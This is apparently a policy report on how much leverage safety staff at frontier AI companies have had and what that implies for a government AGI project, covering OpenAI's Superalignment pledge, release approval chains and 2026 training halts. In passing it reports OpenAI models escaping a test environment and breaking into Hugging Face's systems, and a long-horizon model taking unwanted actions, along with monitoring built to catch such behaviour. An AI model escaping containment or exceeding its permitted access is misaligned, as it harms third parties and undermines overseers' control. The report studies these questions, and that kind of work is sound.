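# What the record of safety teams at frontier AI companies suggests about joining a government AI project

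## The question and where safety staff get their influence

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of capability. Their safety teams work to find, measure or reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Some members of these teams have resigned publicly, signed open letters or described what they asked for and what they got, so outsiders know a fair amount about how far safety staff have changed what their employers do.

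An official US commission has proposed a state project, meaning a government-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across cognitive work. Others have predicted one. Its leaders would probably want to hire safety researchers, and anyone offered a job would have to guess how much they could change from inside. The closest evidence is the history of safety teams at frontier AI companies and the experience of safety engineers and dissenting scientists in older government programmes.

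### What a safety team does

A company trains a large model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, trains it further to make it useful, tests it and lets its own staff use it. The company then usually sells access to the model. Capabilities researchers want a model that solves harder problems, or solves the same problems with less compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run models). Product staff turn the model into a service and care about its price, its speed and what customers will pay for. Safety staff have work to do at every stage. They ask what unwanted things the model might do, what it might help a malicious user do, and whether anyone at the company would notice.

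Much of the work of safety staff is testing. They try to get a model to help plan a biological attack, break into a computer network or evade its supervisors, and they write up how far it got. Each company has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, when it should test and what it must then do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) compared the testing intervals in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's whenever it rose fourfold and Google DeepMind's whenever it rose sixfold. Other safety staff work on alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Others build monitoring tools or study how the models work internally.

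Safety work overlaps with capabilities and product work. For instance, researchers concerned with safety did much to develop the training of models on human ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Companies have commercial reasons to fund this kind of work, so its existence is weak evidence that the people doing it have influence. Their influence is easier to see when a company gives something up for safety, such as by delaying a launch or taking chips away from another team's experiments.

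### Proposals for a state project

The most official proposal appeared in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024), all the commissioners approved the report, and the AGI programme was the top recommendation of 32. The government technology site MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with companies, and wanted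 the Pentagon to give the project a "DX rating", a priority label that puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

Two of the commissioners said a little more in interviews with Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken expected the project to run on contracts with AI companies, and said the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When asked about people losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, but acknowledged that there were risks along the way. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency while China surged ahead than about light regulation. Both men were addressing which country should have AGI, and neither said who inside the project could decide that a model was too dangerous to train further.

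Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected a few more jumps in capability and some frightening demonstrations first, perhaps of help with bioweapons or of autonomous hacking. Officials would then conclude that AGI will decide military contests and that no start-up can protect it from Chinese spies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous computing cluster.

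Aschenbrenner did not think this required nationalisation. The companies might merge "voluntarily" (his inverted commas) or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Researchers would still face a large change, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a facility for classified information and "reduced freedom to leave". In the chapter, he argued for the project partly on safety grounds. Competing companies might all race ahead, whereas a government with a clear lead over its rivals could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. He admitted that he was not very confident a government would handle those choices competently.

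Some people who want a national programme reject the wartime Manhattan Project as a model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme, which was public and led by civilians. Each programme cost about 0.4 per cent of US national output a year, or some $100 billion today, so the disagreement is more about secrecy and purpose than scale. Chessen and Martell would spend heavily on safety and security research because, they argue, serious accidents would destroy public trust. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

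Government direction can also be much looser than this. Hastings-Woodhouse treats a single project under direct state control as the far end of a range, and describes one way to approach it without taking over a company. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. A government that used it to claim most of the advanced chips could effectively prevent private companies from training frontier models, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. Nearer the other end, the state might hold shares in the companies, or buy their models on terms that limit what the companies can refuse. These differences matter to safety staff because they determine who employs them and who can overrule them. Under a contract, a researcher might keep the same job and manager, with a government customer above them both.

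### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had announced no state project to build AGI, though a classified one is possible in principle. The government has announced a good deal of activity with similar names.

The Genesis Mission is the most likely to cause confusion. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as a Department of Energy effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in the first year's cohort. Despite that title, the awards are for AI in science. Much of the AI comes from the companies. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B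 in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force does not build models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its charter gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. At its first official meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

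Supervision of the companies has tightened quickly. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine frontier models for thirty days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

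Two months later, that summary already looked too mild. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that the administration's current approach amounts to approval before release. Three bills before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and one would place government evaluators inside the companies. All three would regulate private developers rather than set up a state project.

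State ownership of AI companies is still only an idea. Trump spoke in June of making the companies "a partnership in this revolution", which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, read as openness to partial government ownership. From the left, Ackerman (2026) demands outright nationalisation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, while the R Street Institute (2026) argues against both ownership and central control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Aschenbrenner's forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true, and the security officials he expected have so far arrived only as supervisors.

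### What counts as leverage

Leverage here means the difference that safety staff make to a decision, compared with what would have been decided without them. Suppose a company's leaders would have a 10 per cent chance of postponing a risky launch without a safety team, and a 40 per cent chance with one. The team's leverage on that decision is 30 percentage points. Leverage can also be negative. If a board would have hesitated over a launch but approves it readily because the company has a safety team, the team has made the launch more likely.

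Someone deciding whether to take a job needs to estimate how much they would add to the team's influence. If the employer would have filled the post anyway, the right comparison is with whoever else would have taken it, and most of the team's influence would exist without the newcomer. One more person can therefore change little, even on a strong team. But a single expert sometimes changes a lot by supplying a test or an argument that nobody else there could have produced.

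Outsiders find the influence of safety staff hard to measure because they can't see what would have happened without it. The best evidence is a plan that was on record before safety staff objected and that changed afterwards. Managers may also drop an idea because they expect the safety team to oppose it, which leaves no such evidence.

Access, status and headcount are much easier to observe than leverage, and people often mistake them for it. Suppose a company has a safety team of sixty, whose head reports to the chief executive and sits in the weekly launch meeting. The team gets ten days to test a new model and finds that it gives usable help with attacks on power stations. The executives discuss the results with the team and add two pages to the document that will accompany the release. They then release the model on the date and with the safeguards they had already chosen. The document's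 readers are better informed, but the team had no leverage over the launch.

### Five sources of leverage

Safety staff who do change decisions draw on one or more of the following.

- Resources are the people, money and compute that safety work receives, and they limit what a team can find out before a decision falls due.
- A release gate is a required approval without which the company may not train a model further, use it internally or release it.
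- Commitments by those at the top are promises from founders, executives or boards that staff can later hold them to.
- The threat to quit works when managers need particular people enough to change a plan in order to keep them.
- Speaking out means taking a concern past one's own managers, to the board, a regulator or the public, so that others press for a different decision.

These sources of influence overlap. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, for example, was a commitment from leadership about resources. A threat to quit also carries more weight if the person leaving is free to explain why.

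This report examines what the leverage of safety staff at frontier AI companies implies about the leverage safety staff would have in a state project. Staff at the companies had some leverage, which came from these five sources. Whether staff in a state project would have more, less or about the same depends on whether the project would strengthen, weaken or preserve each source.

The proposals give some support to each of the three conclusions. Aschenbrenner's hope that a government would have room to slow down for safety suggests that safety staff would have more leverage. His picture of monitored researchers who cannot easily leave suggests less, because quitting and speaking out would be harder. Kuiken's contracts suggest about the same, at least if the existing companies keep doing the work with their existing staff. Any of these conclusions could be wrong if it misjudges how much leverage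 company safety staff really had, or what happens to the sources of that leverage once the government is in charge.

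## Computing power promised to safety work: OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the research. Ten months later the company disbanded the team, and people who knew its work said it had never received the promised computing power.

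### The promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Developers at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models were much smarter than the judges. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Aschenbrenner, who later predicted a government AGI project, was a member.

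The team's plan needed a lot of chips. Its members wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". To do this, they planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in models' internal workings. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their tests detected them. All of this required training and running models, so with too few chips the team could do it only on a small scale.

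OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike welcomed the pledge, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He also said that most of the existing alignment team had joined Superalignment, so the new team was partly the old one renamed, with a much larger promise of compute. The announcement also advertised jobs, so the pledge could help OpenAI recruit before it had provided any of the compute.

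### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

The fullest account of what happened next is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on interviews with six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed every team's compute budget each quarter. Superalignment got its chips through the same process as other teams, and all six people said it got far less than OpenAI had pledged.

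Researchers who needed more compute between reviews could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions, so the managers' side is missing. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike gave much the same account under his own name.

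The team did produce research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, and the stronger one for a future system that people could not fully check. This was close to the centre of the problem OpenAI had described in July. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas but did not say what they were, so it is hard to judge how much was lost.

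Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Sutskever said he trusted the company to make AGI "both safe and beneficial", though under its exit agreements at the time, leavers who criticised it risked losing their shares. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes a post in which Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". In the same series of posts, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

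### What 20 per cent could mean

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had already secured by July 2023, which didn't include compute it acquired later. If the amount secured by then was 100 units, the pledge was 20 units, or 5 units a year if spread evenly over four years. If, for illustration, the company's total compute tripled every year, it would grow from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth. The 5 units a year would then fall from 5 per cent of the total to about 0.2 per cent.

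The team itself did not know whether this reading was right. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. The table shows all three under the same assumptions, as shares of the company's total compute in each year.

| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
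|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

By the fourth year, even the most generous of these is below 1 per cent. Much of the public thought OpenAI had promised more. For example, the law professor Peter Salib wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that OpenAI had pledged "20 percent of its computing resources to the team", which leaves out the 2023 baseline.

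OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not specifically to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted any team's alignment experiments toward the pledge. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since it could cover chips that were under contract but would not arrive for years.

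This makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The team lasted about ten months, so at 5 units a year it should have received about 4. Kahn's sources said the team was nowhere near 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute, but that would also be true of a team with 4 units. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it had until July 2027. The stronger evidence against the company is that managers kept refusing the team's requests after OpenAI had publicly promised it so much, and that OpenAI then closed the team with more than three years left.

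### Why the team ran short

Salib's explanation is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He finds it implausible that OpenAI no longer needed the team because it had solved alignment or realised it would never build anything so dangerous. If that were so, Sutskever and Leike would have been defending an obsolete department when they could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He allows that people at OpenAI might have changed their minds about the danger in good faith. But the company had called its own work an existential threat less than a year before, and he thinks it was irresponsible to close the team so soon, whatever OpenAI had learned since.

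Part of this argument is too strong. Salib says that OpenAI was arguably the best place to do safety work, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had abandoned that work. But Leike went to Anthropic, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He might have left because a competitor offered better conditions for the same research, even if OpenAI still cared about safety to some extent.

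The refused requests are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Every team at an AI company wants more chips, and Kahn does not report how often managers turned down product or capabilities teams. If they refused nearly everyone, Superalignment's experience would be less telling. Even so, a team that had been publicly promised a fifth of the company's compute should have had priority over most others.

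A more specific explanation is office politics. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. A staff revolt soon brought Altman back, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May. According to some reports, he still led the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he was not involved after Thanksgiving. They also said that he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of these people said that the team's problems got worse after the crisis.

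One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse in November. But if the dissenting source is right, the team lacked chips even when Sutskever, one of its leaders, was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, which is a reason to put less weight on his role. Only about four months passed between the launch and the crisis, enough for one or two quarterly budgets, so both accounts rest on a short period.

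After Leike's posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. There is a reasonable case for this, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find its faults sooner and try their ideas on the newest systems. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to merging the team into the wider research division, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

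This explanation is less convincing as an account of the shortage, though. Altman and Brockman published it only after the resignations. OpenAI had also said in 2023 that Superalignment's work would add to its existing efforts to make current models safer, and that the team would run experiments on existing models. The change of method was therefore largely a decision to stop funding research on future systems separately. Meyer also cites a report that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in the same month that it closed the team. One would expect the tests to have been given more time if the company had moved its effort into testing current models.

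The most likely explanation combines the first two. OpenAI's managers did not rank long-term alignment research high enough to give it chips that other teams wanted, but while Sutskever was there he could sometimes get them to provide the chips anyway. The change of method helps explain what OpenAI did with the team's members.

### A promise that depended on one person

Sutskever's standing mattered so much because the pledge gave the team almost nothing else to rely on. Without an agreed measure of the promised computing power, Leike could not show in a budget meeting that the company was behind by a specific amount, and could only say that his team needed more, as every other team leader could.

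OpenAI named two people to lead the research, but it made nobody responsible for getting them the promised compute. The executives who controlled the budget also had to supply chips to the rest of the company. Each refusal covered only one request in one quarter, so a manager could make it without deciding to abandon the pledge.

Finally, the announcement specified no consequences if the company fell short. The board could have intervened in principle, but after November 2023 Sutskever and several of the directors who had voted with him were no longer on it. The team then had to rely on its leaders to persuade the company, and it had lost Sutskever, the more persuasive of the two.

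OpenAI could have promised the same amount of computing power in a way that was harder to break. It could have reserved a particular cluster of chips for alignment research, written down an amount for each quarter, and required the board's approval to take any of it back. Leike could then have proved a shortfall within three months. Managers who wanted the chips would have had to ask for them, rather than the team having to plead for them. A hostile board could still have given the chips away, but it would have had to do so openly.

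The published figure did give outsiders a way to measure Leike's complaint about compute, and it gave Kahn a story about a broken promise. But the team no longer existed by the time that story appeared. Safety staff have more leverage with a number they can enforce while they are still doing the research than with one that can embarrass the company afterwards.

### Where the people and projects went

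Alignment research continued at OpenAI after Superalignment ended, but many of the researchers left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April but still had friends at the company, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. John Schulman, another co-founder, left to join Leike at Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. Kokotajlo did not think anyone had organised the departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up". He also said some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

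In October 2024 OpenAI broke up a second team, AGI Readiness, which considered policies to help the company and the rest of the world prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years. He was on good terms with the company, which offered to support his later work. He said he was leaving because he wanted more independence and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. According to his message to colleagues, reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter, the team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist. The other staff joined various teams, and some of their projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment.

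Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified about the same events in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the company offered members of the team the chance to find other jobs there. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that developing AI takes an enormous amount of compute, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". According to the newspaper's account of her testimony, OpenAI closed Superalignment at the end of 2024 as well, but the reports published in May of that year are more reliable on the date.

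Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which differs from Superalignment's technical research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company closed it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". A project that began in AGI Readiness and moved to Mission Alignment could thus have had its team closed twice in about sixteen months.

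There may have been a fourth case in July 2026, involving the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Moving safety researchers to other teams need not reduce the amount of safety research, and it may improve some of it. Kokotajlo's friends kept working on similar problems after the change. But a separate team has a budget that someone can compare with a promise, and a leader who can argue for it. Researchers spread across a company depend on their managers' priorities. Campbell's experience shows another drawback, since the offer of a different job was no use to someone who had joined to do a particular kind of work.

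### Compute for safety in 2026

OpenAI now spends considerable compute on at least one kind of safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August 2026 the company introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work, which adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. It also stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its own research systems. In July, OpenAI models in a test of hacking skills had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. Because that incident was behind the decision, it is difficult to know how much credit safety staff deserve, though somebody had to have a workable monitoring system in mind when the leadership wanted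 one.

The resemblance to the 20 per cent of 2023 is a coincidence. The monitoring is an overhead on some of OpenAI's activities, separate from the budget for alignment research. But if OpenAI does three times as much of its riskiest work next year, the compute for monitoring will roughly triple too, without a new budget decision, as long as the company keeps the rule and the overhead stays the same. Superalignment's fixed 5 units a year would have become a tiny share of the company's compute. However, monitoring is for systems that OpenAI already has, while Superalignment's task was to learn how to control systems that nobody had yet built.

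## Who can stop a model at OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI's safety staff can stop a model only by persuading someone else to stop it. They test the model and recommend what to do, but the chief executive decides, and only the board can reverse the decision. The rules were much the same when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after a very short round of safety tests, and when it halted training and cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

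### The approval chain at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the procedure for models that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, which in cybersecurity could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

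OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

Before releasing a model, staff run automated tests on it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior people from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the tests leave the group unsure, it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

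When a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how the harm could happen and how well the planned protections work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. It sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated.

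| Step | Who acts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and report the results | Safety staff | Advice |
| Settle unclear cases of whether the framework covers a model | Safety Advisory Group | Final decision |
| Judge whether the model has crossed a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Advice |
| Judge whether the safeguards are good enough | Safety Advisory Group | Advice |
| Accept the remaining risk and approve or refuse release | Chief executive or designee | Final decision, unless the board intervenes |
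| Review the decision and delay a release | Safety and Security Committee | Veto |
| Reverse the decision or order a different course | Board | Veto |

Management can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so a member who opposes too many launches may not be reappointed. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

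The group's advice still has some influence. OpenAI has to document its decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore leaves a record that staff and directors can find. The public promises about High and Critical models also strengthen the group's position. Once the group finds that a model is Critical, managers who want to carry on as normal must either reject the finding or break the promise.

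One clause weakens the group's position by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Someone at OpenAI who argues for a delay may therefore have to address what another company has done.

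In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Its bar for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But it refers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release, so it gives safety staff no new veto.

### The board's committee and Paul Christiano

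The Safety and Security Committee can overrule management, but its members are directors, not safety staff. OpenAI created it two weeks after launching GPT-4o. Altman was one of its first members, so he would help oversee his own decisions (Fortune, 2024). He left in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee.

In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but only the board can reverse a decision. The difference would matter if the committee wanted to stop a launch and the rest of the board did not.

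The committee gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company promised that in safety and security decisions, it would put those concerns ahead of financial ones. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Because its proceedings are confidential, he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders don't know whether it has used its veto.

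In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is also joining the company's board, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on it. He remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

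Christiano therefore shares the committee's power to delay releases and demand information, but has no veto of his own. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having "final authority" over releases, but it has that authority only when it chooses to intervene. His expertise may matter more than his formal powers, because a director who has run alignment research can question a test report without relying on management to explain it. He is also unlikely to be complacent, since he has warned, according to the same article, that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

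### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and lawmakers increasingly use them to hold the companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists the features that such frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. A promise to halt is less useful to safety staff if someone else decides whether those conditions have been met.

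The table compares the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, published in 2025.

| Company | Who decides | What safety staff contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body must find the case for a model's safety adequate before general release | The evidence that the body judges |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers, after reviewing the assessment of a model's risks | Tests and advice |
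| xAI | The company assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks | Depends on who the owners are and what management lets them do |

Google DeepMind comes closest to a real release gate, because a dangerous model can't go on general sale until a body makes a positive finding, but the company chooses that body's members. At all three companies, as at OpenAI, a safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous has to convince someone more senior.

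### Nine days to test GPT-4o

The weakness of this position was clear in May 2024, when, as Meyer recounted, staff reportedly had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The people running the tests could not extend the deadline. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, then in use, the advisory group also made recommendations, management decided and the board could reverse the decision.

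A deadline like that weakens the advisory group's advice. If a test produces a strange result on the seventh day, staff have two days to find out whether it reflects a real danger or a faulty test. The group may then have to choose between recommending a delay on little evidence and recommending a launch because nobody has confirmed a danger.

OpenAI told the Washington Post that July that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It gives a fuller account of its preparations in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where it reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave. They had access to versions of the model for several months before the launch.

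Both accounts can be true. Outsiders may have spent months on early versions while employees had nine days to test a nearly finished model. The early work would have caught faults that persisted throughout training, but not those that appeared only in the final version. It also doesn't resolve the complaint that the people responsible for the last round of tests lacked the authority to decide how long it should take.

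### Training halts in the summer of 2026

OpenAI halted work on safety grounds several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model while it developed better tests.

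The Hugging Face breach happened the same month. Nolan (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised more testing and tighter security before any release. It also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required.

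The largest halt was the two-week training pause, which became public on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard.

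OpenAI did not follow the framework exactly. If a model is Critical, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under its strictest security rules. This can be defended, since in early August the company had only failed to rule out Critical capability and was still writing the new rules. But management had to decide how much development to halt based on the evidence, and the framework gave safety staff no way to insist on a complete halt.

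Safety staff at OpenAI did gain some authority over work in progress. The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the closest OpenAI's published rules come to giving safety staff a veto, but it applies only to a single piece of work during an emergency. Staff could not use it to hold back a model that had triggered no alarm.

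OpenAI wrote that the halts caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the idle training runs and the monitoring.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company launched it as GPT-6 Astra later that month. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of Astra with tools, which again required significant compute. Less than two months passed between the first warning about the Critical threshold and the launch.

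OpenAI also believed, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, customers were better protected from its models than outsiders were from its own experiments. A safety check applied only at release would not have helped, because the breach happened before any release was due.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

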